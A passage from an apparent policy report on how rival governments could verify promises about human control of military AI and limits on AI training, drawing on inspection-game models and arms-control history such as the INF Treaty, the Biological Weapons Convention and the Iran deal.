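In the nuclear case, building the system has to count as the breach, because discovering the system after a launch would be too late. The other three promises concern conduct, so to check them, a rival has to find out what happened in a particular attack.

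In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have separated by the time the drones arrive. Pentagon rules let an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but do not specify how narrowly the group must be defined. If the drones hunt down each tank, governments could disagree about whether an officer approved every strike or the machines chose the targets.

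Human approval can also be too quick to provide much control. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the approvals equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per attack. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Even careful approval can rest on bad information. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because their data was out of date.

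Washington and Beijing also define autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five features of the weapons it wanted to address, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working stop button is therefore autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese one. If both governments renounced "autonomous weapons", only the United States would be giving up that drone. Even allies use different definitions. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counted three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners.

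Bessent's accounts of the Shenzhen understanding range from something like human approval of each strike to human approval of only the start of a major operation, so they don't show which of these promises the two presidents made.

### Published doctrine

A rival can most easily start checking these promises by reading published rules. The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

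The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The requirement includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

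The directive comes closest to the weakest of the four promises, in which a person sets limits beforehand. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or to break off or request further instructions. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive did not require a "human in the loop". The revised policy keeps the looser standard of appropriate judgment. The official who told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop was therefore describing a stricter practice than the directive requires.

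The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and review it every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they mean a rival can't rely on today's wording for long.

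Publishing doctrine reveals almost no secrets. It shows what a government is willing to tell its own officers, and other states can quote it back later, but it doesn't show how the rules are applied. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that Directive 3000.09 does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and called for limits on the use of waivers.

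Staffing is a better guide to how seriously a government takes its rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A government that relied heavily on such oversight would probably have filled more of them, though the vacancies don't prove that officers ignore the directive.

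China has published position papers on military AI for UN meetings, but it is not known to have published comparable rules for its own forces. American officials therefore have less to check Xi's words against than Chinese officials have for Trump's.

### Command procedures and physical steps

Command procedures specify who can give an order, who has to confirm it and how it reaches the weapon. They could show that every authorised route to a nuclear launch passes through a person, but they could not rule out unauthorised or secret routes.

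The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). A few duty officers in a bunker could order the launch of the remaining missiles if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and communications with the high command had failed. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step. Outsiders learned of Perimeter only after the Cold War, so Washington could not have checked at the time whether the system included those officers.

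Sharing detailed procedures for human control is dangerous because a rival would learn which people and communication links to attack first, and how long the system takes to respond. Two governments could still tell each other that a person has to authorise every launch, and roughly at what stage, without giving names, locations or timings.

Physical steps are harder to change than written procedures. In an American launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and a second centre normally has to send a matching command. Designers could add a similar step to other weapons, such as a switch that a person has to close to connect the targeting computer to the trigger. An inspector could confirm that the switch worked and that the weapon wouldn't fire without it.

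Showing inspectors that a weapon cannot fire until someone turns a key or closes a switch would prove that the inspected weapon needed that step on that day. But a motor could turn the key or close the switch instead of a person, and technicians could later wire around it. Inspectors would need to see the circuits, which might reveal how to disable the weapon, and they would need to return or leave seals to detect later changes.

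A switch on each drone also has little military appeal, because a person can close it only before take-off. After that, human approval depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control. A state that promises to approve each strike has to accept that some of its drones will turn back when they lose contact.

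### Observed exercises

Foreign officers can watch how people and machines divide the work in a military exercise. The Vienna Document of 2011 is a precedent. Its parties, which include European and North American states but not China, agreed to invite observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops.

An exercise on human control would be more informative if the observers could interfere with it. They could cut the radio link without warning and see whether the drones stop, or add a civilian vehicle to the target area and see whether the operator notices. Passing these tests would show that the unit knew how to operate with human approval and that its weapons could wait for it, but not that the unit would do so in a war, when waiting might get people killed.

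The host would reveal to observers its reaction times and what its weapons do when they lose contact. A rival could use that information to overwhelm the operators with targets or to cause an accident. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego warns that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, because an incident could make the United States lose access to foreign bases (Gallego 2026). A host that feared this would probably show observers an old system or a simplified scenario.

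### Sealed logs

Sealed logs may be the most useful evidence about individual strikes. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the weapon and its control station would record what the sensors showed, what the operator saw and what the operator did. The military would keep the record but give a treaty organisation a cryptographic commitment to it, so that the military could not alter the record later. After a disputed attack, the organisation could ask to see the record.

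Checking records works better for strikes than it would for secret training runs, because an attack leaves evidence that the victim can see. If a drone hits a convoy at 14:10, the attacked state knows the time and place and can ask for the matching record. A missing record would be a breach, even if nobody could prove what the software had done.

Suppose a log shows that an operator approved a strike two seconds after the target appeared on the screen. If the log is genuine, it proves that someone with the operator's credentials pressed the button, but not that the person thought about the decision. Investigators could learn more from the approval times of many strikes. If an operator approved 200 targets in a row and never took longer than three seconds, human approval was probably a formality. A state could also fake the approvals with software, unless both sides trusted the recording device.

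Sharing the log of a strike reveals what the sensors could detect and how the military chose its targets. A neutral panel could examine the log in private and report only whether a person had approved the strike. But officials might still refuse to share it during a war, when its contents are most valuable to the enemy.

The directive already requires technologies that "relevant personnel" can audit, so some American weapons probably keep suitable records. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS. A rival would see only what Congress made public, but could compare that with its own observations.

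Logs are much less useful for checking the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. They could help two governments investigate a false alarm, but after an automated launch the governments might not survive to request them.

### Who has joined and who has declined

Governments have discussed military AI in three main settings since 2023. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United Nations has continued to host talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014.

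| Text | Joined or voted for it | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia and India |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 states, including the United States | Russia and India voted against; China abstained |
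| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | More than 150 states | The United States and Russia voted against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

None of these texts is legally binding or provides for inspections. The change in the American position is the clearest evidence in the table. The United States led this diplomacy in 2023 but by February 2026 would not sign even a non-binding declaration. Nine months later, Bessent reported an understanding with China on much the same subject. The administration may simply prefer bilateral deals to multilateral ones, but its refusals still make a broad reading of the Shenzhen promise less plausible.

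China's refusals are weaker evidence of its position on nuclear weapons. The first draft of the American declaration, in February 2023, said that states should maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version in November left this out, but the Seoul text included it. China declined to join the Seoul text in September 2024, but two months later Xi accepted a similar sentence in Lima. China evidently objected to something other than the nuclear principle, perhaps the rest of the text or the states behind it.

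The detailed UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any participating state can block a text. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. According to Just Security, the expert group was still discussing draft text in 2025, and disagreement over definitions was one reason the talks had not met their main goals. The group scheduled its last session before the convention's November 2026 review conference for 31 August to 4 September. A growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want a ban or regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Broad support would not solve the problem of checking, because a state could join a treaty and still run its drones with or without human control.

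### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

Critics argue that promises to keep military AI under human control restrain only honest governments. A careful government might delay its own weapons because it believes a rival that is cheating. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Defenders reply that both sides fear accidents, so they give up little by making the promise, and that it gives officers a rule to follow.

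Which view is right depends on the payoffs. Suppose an accidental nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, and an automated launch system has a 0.2% chance of causing one each year. The system then does 2 units of harm a year, on average, to both its owner and the rival. Suppose also that faster launch is worth 1 unit a year to the owner. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps a human | B automates |
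|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **A automates** | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

A does better to keep a human in control of launches whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A false promise from B can't trick A into choosing the wrong launch system, because A would make the same choice if it knew that B was lying. B gives up nothing by keeping the promise, but the promise changes little. It could still do harm if A responded by neglecting other protection, such as submarines that would survive an attack.

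Fear of a surprise attack changes this result. Suppose that if its rival has automated, a state fears losing its leaders before they can order a response, so automation is worth 3 to it instead of 1. If both automate, each gets −1. If only B automates, A still gets −2. A should therefore automate if it expects B to. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping a human. Keeping a human is worth −2(1 − *q*) to A, while automating is worth −1 whatever B does, so A should keep a human only when *q* is above one half.

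A promise can now do both good and harm. If the true probability is 40% and the promise persuades A that it is 70%, A keeps a human and loses 0.2 on average by doing so. If the true probability is 70% and A would have put it at 40% without the promise, A would have automated and lost 0.4. In this example, A loses more from unjustified suspicion than from misplaced trust. But a promise that requires no sacrifice should rarely change A's estimate that much, so it matters mainly when A's estimate is already close to 50%.

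Countries have much less incentive to keep a promise that a human will approve each strike. Suppose a drone that acts alone has a 1% chance per mission of hitting the wrong target, and its owner rates the harm of that mistake at 10. The average harm per mission is then 0.1, while the benefit of avoiding jamming and delay might be 1. Each side would automate regardless of what the other did, even if both would be safer with human approval. The critics are right about this promise, because if nobody can check it, it would restrain only a side that intended to keep it.

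American policy suggests that Washington is unlikely to be lulled into complacency. The June memorandum says that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also setting up such a command and has given officials near-term deadlines for the work. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. A government can want this freedom without planning to use it, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt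 an American promise that humans would approve every strike.

The argument that a norm guides officers is strongest for nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that separate offices automate the analysis of warnings, the choice of response and the transmission of orders, each for a sensible reason, until the person at the end has little left to decide. Neither government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine in a single step. A public promise gives an officer or a lawyer grounds to object to the smaller steps. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies a similar gap in the rules for conventional weapons, and argues that the software linking sensors, analysis and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right.

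People can also catch mistakes that a machine would act on. In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. Each government therefore has a good reason, in its own interest, to keep a person involved in such decisions.

Starting a major military operation is closer to the nuclear case than to a drone strike, so both governments are most likely to keep Bessent's narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding, though that version would also change their behaviour least.

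## Deciding how much inspection is enough and whether states will accept it

Inspectors need to catch only enough breaches to make a government expect to lose by cheating. But even that much inspection can expose secrets a government wants to protect, so states may refuse the amount an agreement needs.

### The chance of detection that deters

Let *g* be what a state gains from a breach that nobody discovers, and *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping its promise. If the chance of detection is *d*, the breach is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL* to the state on average. Cheating stops paying once

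*d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 12, the threshold is 4/(4 + 12), or 25%. Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general in *Applications of Inspection Games*. The condition also gives the 32% threshold in Gan's model of a pause, where a state gains 0.7 from a secret advance and loses 1.5 if caught.

The chance of detection needed to deter a breach depends on what a state would lose if caught as well as what it would gain by cheating. If the other parties would respond weakly, so that the loss was only 4, inspectors would need a 50% chance of detecting the breach. If the breach might bring a decisive lead worth 36, they would need a 75% chance even with the loss at 12.

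Several weak methods can reach the threshold together. If six independent methods each have a 5% chance of exposing a breach, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will. The 5% figure is deliberately low for the six layers that Baker and colleagues recommend, since they intend a full version of each layer to be able to verify compliance alone.

Inspection deters a government tempted to cheat only if that government believes it is likely enough to be caught. If inspectors are better than governments think, they will catch some cheating that a more accurate reputation could have deterred.

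### What a sample of sites can find

Visits to data centres take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, so inspectors have to choose a sample.

Suppose a country has 100 declared sites, five of them are in breach, and inspectors visit ten at random. The first visit misses the breaches with probability 95/100, the second with probability 94/99, and so on down to 86/91 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a 58% chance that all ten visits miss, so inspectors have a 42% chance of finding at least one breach if a visit to a site in breach always exposes it. If such a visit has a 50% chance of exposing the breach, the figure falls to 23%, just below the 25% threshold.

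A state that puts its whole forbidden project in one place is harder to catch. Inspectors who visit 10 of 100 sites then have only a 10% chance of finding it, and would need to visit 25 to reach the threshold.

They can do better by concentrating on the sites where cheating would be worth most. Suppose a breach is worth 4 at each of the ten largest sites and only 0.5 at each of the other 90. With the loss still at 12, the thresholds are 25% for the large sites and 4% for the small ones. Three random visits to large sites and four to small ones give each large site a 30% chance of being visited and each small site a 4.4% chance, so seven visits deter a single breach anywhere. Ten visits spread evenly across all 100 sites would give each large site only a 10% chance, which is too low to deter a breach there.

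### Why inspectors have to be unpredictable

An inspection game is a model in which one side decides when or where to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat, each anticipating the other's choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s. In a classic version by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected state can count the visits, and the inspector catches a breach only by visiting in the period when it happens.

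Suppose the inspector has one visit a year and the state can cheat in any one quarter. If the state knows the date, it will cheat in a different quarter. Even a surprise visit in the first quarter leaves the state free to cheat in the other three. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the inspector's best schedule. If the state gains 4 from undetected cheating and loses 12 if caught, the inspector should visit with probability 1/7 in the first quarter and, if the visit is still unused, 1/6 in the second, 1/5 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The state can still expect to gain about 1.7, because it can wait for the visit and cheat afterwards if any quarters remain.

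A treaty could avoid this problem and still average one visit a year by giving each quarter an independent 25% chance of a visit. The chance of a visit would then meet the 25% threshold every quarter, and the state could not use past visits to predict the next one. The inspector's workload would be uneven, however, with no visits in 32% of years and two or more in 26%.

Inspectors can safely announce these odds as long as they keep the dates secret. In von Stengel's model, a state facing an inspector who has committed to the random schedule acts legally as long as visits remain. The best schedule also doesn't depend on whether the state has already cheated undetected, which is useful because inspectors wouldn't know.

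Dresher's game understates the chance of detecting large training runs, which can last for months and leave records that a later visit might find. It better fits brief activities, such as copying a model to an undeclared site.

Random visits are also hard to arrange in practice. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model, fines should have just covered the cost of random checks. They fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any tickets were checked. Foreign inspectors who need visas and an escort could also be noticed before they inspect anything.

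### Why heavier penalties can reduce inspection

When inspection is expensive, raising the penalty for cheating may not be a cheaper way to deter it, because the inspecting government also responds to incentives. Suppose each visit costs that government 1 and catching a breach is worth 10 to it. It will then pay for visits only if it expects to find a breach at least 10% of the time. Suppose also that the other state will cheat only if the chance of a visit is below 25%. The only stable outcome is for visits to occur 25% of the time and breaches 10% of the time.

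If the loss from getting caught triples from 12 to 36, the threshold falls to 4/40, and the inspecting government can cut its visits to 10%. Breaches stay at 10%, because their rate depends only on what a visit costs the inspecting government and how much it gains from catching a breach.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this prediction with 196 people over 30 rounds. Some could steal from one another for a gain of 5 points, while others could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for catching a thief. The theory predicted that raising the fine from 6 points to 25 would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%, but both inspections and thefts fell. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to people calculating less thoroughly than the theory assumes.

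Governments with much more at stake may calculate more carefully, but heavier penalties would probably deter some breaches. Inspections could still decline because it is easy to cut the budget of a programme that has found nothing for five years. A treaty can guard against this by fixing a minimum rate of inspection that no party can lower alone. Heavier penalties would then add to deterrence, since the inspecting government could no longer respond by inspecting less.

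### How far to trust an alarm

Tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose 1% of sites are in breach, and a test is right 95% of the time for both compliant sites and those in breach. The table shows the results if inspectors test 10,000 sites and retest only those that test positive, assuming the tests' errors are independent.

| | Sites in breach | Compliant sites | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
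| All sites | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Alarm on the first test | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Alarm on the first two | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Alarm on all three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The first alarm is usually false because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. Follow-up tests remove most of these errors but modestly reduce the share of breaches caught. Inspectors who wait for three alarms catch 86% of the breaches at the sites they test, compared with 95% if they act on the first.

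These gains depend on the errors being independent. If a company's customer service draws power in the same pattern as a training run, a second power reading will probably produce the same error, so the follow-up should use a different kind of evidence, such as a visit or a rerun of some of the declared work.

Punishing a state after a single alarm could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. With 20 compliant sites and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, a state has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of tests. If a round with any alarms brought a penalty of 12 units, the state would lose 7.7 units per round on average while complying. In Avenhaus's model, this would raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 25% to 73%, because complying would no longer protect the state from punishment. Combining several detection methods makes this worse, since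 their false alarms add up along with their detections.

Inspectors can usually reduce false alarms by making a test less sensitive, but they will then miss more breaches. If an inspector can announce a policy in advance, Avenhaus advises accepting the lowest rate of false alarms that still deters cheating.

Follow-up checks also expose more of a site to inspectors, and about five in six first alarms involve no violation. A government that has done nothing wrong may therefore have good reason to refuse a follow-up check.

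### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is what they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

Suppose inspectors need a 25% chance of detection, and the rival that sends them values keeping the agreement at 3. The table compares three levels of inspection at a civilian site and a military base.

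| Inspection | Chance of detection | Value of secrets learned, civilian site | Value of secrets learned, military base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared buildings | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 90% | 5 | 10 |

At the civilian site, inspectors can detect enough cheating by visiting declared buildings, and what they learn harms the inspected state less than the agreement benefits it. No level of inspection meets both conditions at the military base, so the agreement fails there even though both governments would prefer it to an arms race, and even if neither intends to cheat.

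In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only whether each was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each would learn of a breach immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. Until a breach occurred, both would save the cost of the race. This result assumes that enough access can always make cheating visible. That is doubtful for AI, because a person standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025).

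### The historical evidence

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and reporters could observe a battleship that took years to build in an open dockyard, but they could not weigh it, which helps explain how navies got away with building ships that exceeded the weight limits. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspections, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military use. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

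Satellites allowed Washington and Moscow to verify limits on missiles in fixed silos without sending inspectors, but they weren't enough to verify the ban on mobile missiles in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials eventually concluded that they couldn't let Soviet inspectors into American plants on those terms. The final deal relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

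Iraq shows the trade-off at its worst. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. The United States was also supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

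Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The recordings are strong evidence that fear of exposure influenced Iraq's behaviour. It is harder to accept Coe and Vaynman's further argument that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) places more weight on Iraq's belief that the United States would keep punishing it whatever it did. If Pauly is right, even inspections that revealed no secrets might have failed, because Iraq expected nothing in return for cooperating.

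The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests the trade-off is important, but not that it caused all that spending. The study is most convincing on why governments limited some weapons and not others, because the same governments accepted limits where inspection was safe or unnecessary and refused them where it was dangerous.

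### Secrets inside a data centre

AI data centres hold several kinds of secret. Unlike a missile, a large model can be stolen by copying its weights, which might occupy a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The code may contain training methods that a rival could use to catch up, and an engineer who saw it could remember the main idea without copying anything. The same chips may run intelligence or military work, so records of that work could reveal how a government plans to fight.

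Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist giving a rival even a full list of the chips' locations, since it would help the rival choose targets. This objection is weaker for large civilian sites, which rivals have probably already found by satellite.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is more severe for some promises than for others. Counting chips at a commercial data centre reveals very little. Checking what those chips computed requires inspectors to examine records that contain secrets. At a military site, either kind of check could be unacceptable.

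The United States and China also have different things to protect. American companies generally have more advanced models, while China's government keeps more of its political and economic affairs secret. Each government could therefore find the other's preferred form of inspection unfair.

Companies may object even if their governments don't. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest data centres and designing the visits to protect such secrets. This would exempt most companies from inspection, but the largest centres also hold the most valuable models.

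### Ways to reveal less

**Limited-purpose sensors.** The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues is a close counterpart to the missile-factory sensor. It would send inspectors only cryptographic commitments, and the operator would control when these messages were sent so that the inspectors' equipment couldn't leak secrets through tiny delays. But the operator would have to keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement required, and an archive of everything that had entered or left a data centre would be a valuable target for spies.

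A joint, neutral data centre that released only test results would protect secrets better than letting inspectors read the records, but it would put both sides' most sensitive data in one building. Test results can also reveal secrets, since a rival free to run any test on a military model would soon learn the model's strengths and weaknesses. The two sides would therefore have to agree on which tests to allow, as well as on the facility itself.

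Coe and Vaynman point out that if a third party ran the centre, each state would still have to trust it to report the other side's breaches and to keep spies out. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, so governments have reason to doubt that a third party would keep spies out.

Governments could keep commercial AI centres away from military bases, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start now, before any agreement exists. Scher and Thiergart also propose separating AI chips from other computing, which they consider highly feasible within one to two years. Sites that mix the two are harder to check because the other machines' electricity use can hide what the AI chips are doing.

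Separation makes civilian inspections safer but leaves open what happens at the military sites. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Iran still needed nuclear material to build a weapon, so monitoring the production of that material limited what Iran could do at the bases. But a military data centre with enough chips could carry out an entire forbidden training run by itself.

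An exemption for military sites would need a limit on chips. Exempting 1,000 H100s in total would be fairly safe, because they would need years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but 100,000 could do it in a month. Armed forces that depend on AI are unlikely to accept a limit of 1,000 for long.

Harack and colleagues suggest studying a compromise in which armed forces keep chips in sealed, monitored containers at secret locations. Inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. The arrangement is appealing in principle, but it would rule out the remote location checks that could help inspectors notice stolen or diverted chips. Nobody has shown, either, that the monitoring equipment could send data without revealing its location.

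Negotiators are more likely to agree on terms if they don't insist on detecting every violation. American officials knew that the inspections they proposed for intermediate-range missiles could miss some Soviet violations, but they judged the risk acceptable. If a 30% chance of detection would deter a breach, the inspections needed to reach 90% could expose enough secrets to make the other government refuse inspection altogether.

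## Following a promise from announcement to confirmed compliance

After leaders announce an agreement, outsiders usually wait months for confirmation that anyone has acted on it. American inspectors first entered Soviet missile sites 206 days after the signing of the 1987 missile treaty. Iran completed the first steps of its 2015 nuclear deal 186 days after the negotiators finished. In both cases, specific documents and events marked the progress during those months.

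### The stages and their evidence

| Stage | What shows that it has happened | Example for a limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | One document that both governments publish | A limit of 10²⁶ operations with a start date |
| Legal acceptance | Ratification papers, an executive agreement or a new law | A statute that obliges developers to obey the limit |
| Baseline declaration | A dated list of sites and equipment | A register of data centres and their chips |
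| First inspection | A record of which sites inspectors entered | Inspectors count the chips at declared sites |
| Certified steps | An inspectorate's statement that a party has completed a specified act | Confirmation that an operator has disconnected a cluster |
| Reciprocal benefits | An order lifting sanctions, a payment or a delivery | Admission to joint safety research |
| Routine checks | Inspection reports at regular intervals | Quarterly comparisons of computing records with declared work |
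| Handling of disputes | A meeting or ruling of a joint body | A commission examines an unexplained training run |

Agreements can skip stages or take them in a different order. Skipping the baseline declaration is the most damaging omission, because inspectors then have no list to check for discrepancies. An incident channel needs fewer stages than a limit on training, because the only equipment to declare is the terminals at each end, and a successful test message replaces an inspection.

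### The INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went through every stage. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. An attached memorandum listed each side's missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November, so the two governments had exchanged baseline declarations before the treaty took effect. The US Senate consented by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June.

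In baseline inspections from 1 July to 29 August 1988, each side's teams visited the other's declared sites and checked what they found against the list. Inspectors then watched the missiles being burned, exploded or crushed. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Each side benefited mainly from the destruction of the other's missiles, so neither had to wait long to benefit.

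The total covers only the missiles the two governments declared. In 1990 Western governments learned that Moscow had given dozens of SS-23s, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling the American negotiators. The number was small, and Moscow said the missiles no longer belonged to it. The inspectors' count could not have revealed them because they were not at any declared site.

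The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, later 15 and then 10, and all inspections ended on 31 May 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. The treaty's dispute body met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. Russia denied the charge and displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, but inspecting a canister could not establish the missile's range. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

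The inspectors' findings in 1991 were sound, but they could not show what Russia would do 15 years later. An AI agreement would need continuing inspections even more, because an operator can reconnect a cluster of chips much faster than a state can design and build a new missile.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 to 1992

The Biological Weapons Convention stopped after the second stage. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, giving the parties nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. It did not require them to list their stocks or allow inspections, so nobody could certify that the Soviet Union had destroyed anything.

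The Soviet Union expanded its programme instead, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States, which had no right to inspect the plant, could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The detection lag, from the day the convention took effect to Pasechnik's defection, was more than 14 years.

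Member states later tried to add some of the missing stages. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checked the Soviet declarations, which hid the programme. Negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal.

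For most of those 14 years, the Soviet Union's public record looked much like that of a country with no germ weapons to destroy. Signing and then publishing nothing was normal under the convention, so other governments could learn very little from Soviet silence. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI leaves outsiders in a similar position, except that they also lack an agreed text.

### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2018

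The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal made its main benefits depend on certified steps. Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, concluded the deal on 14 July 2015, and the UN Security Council endorsed it six days later. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment and did not ask for the Senate's consent.

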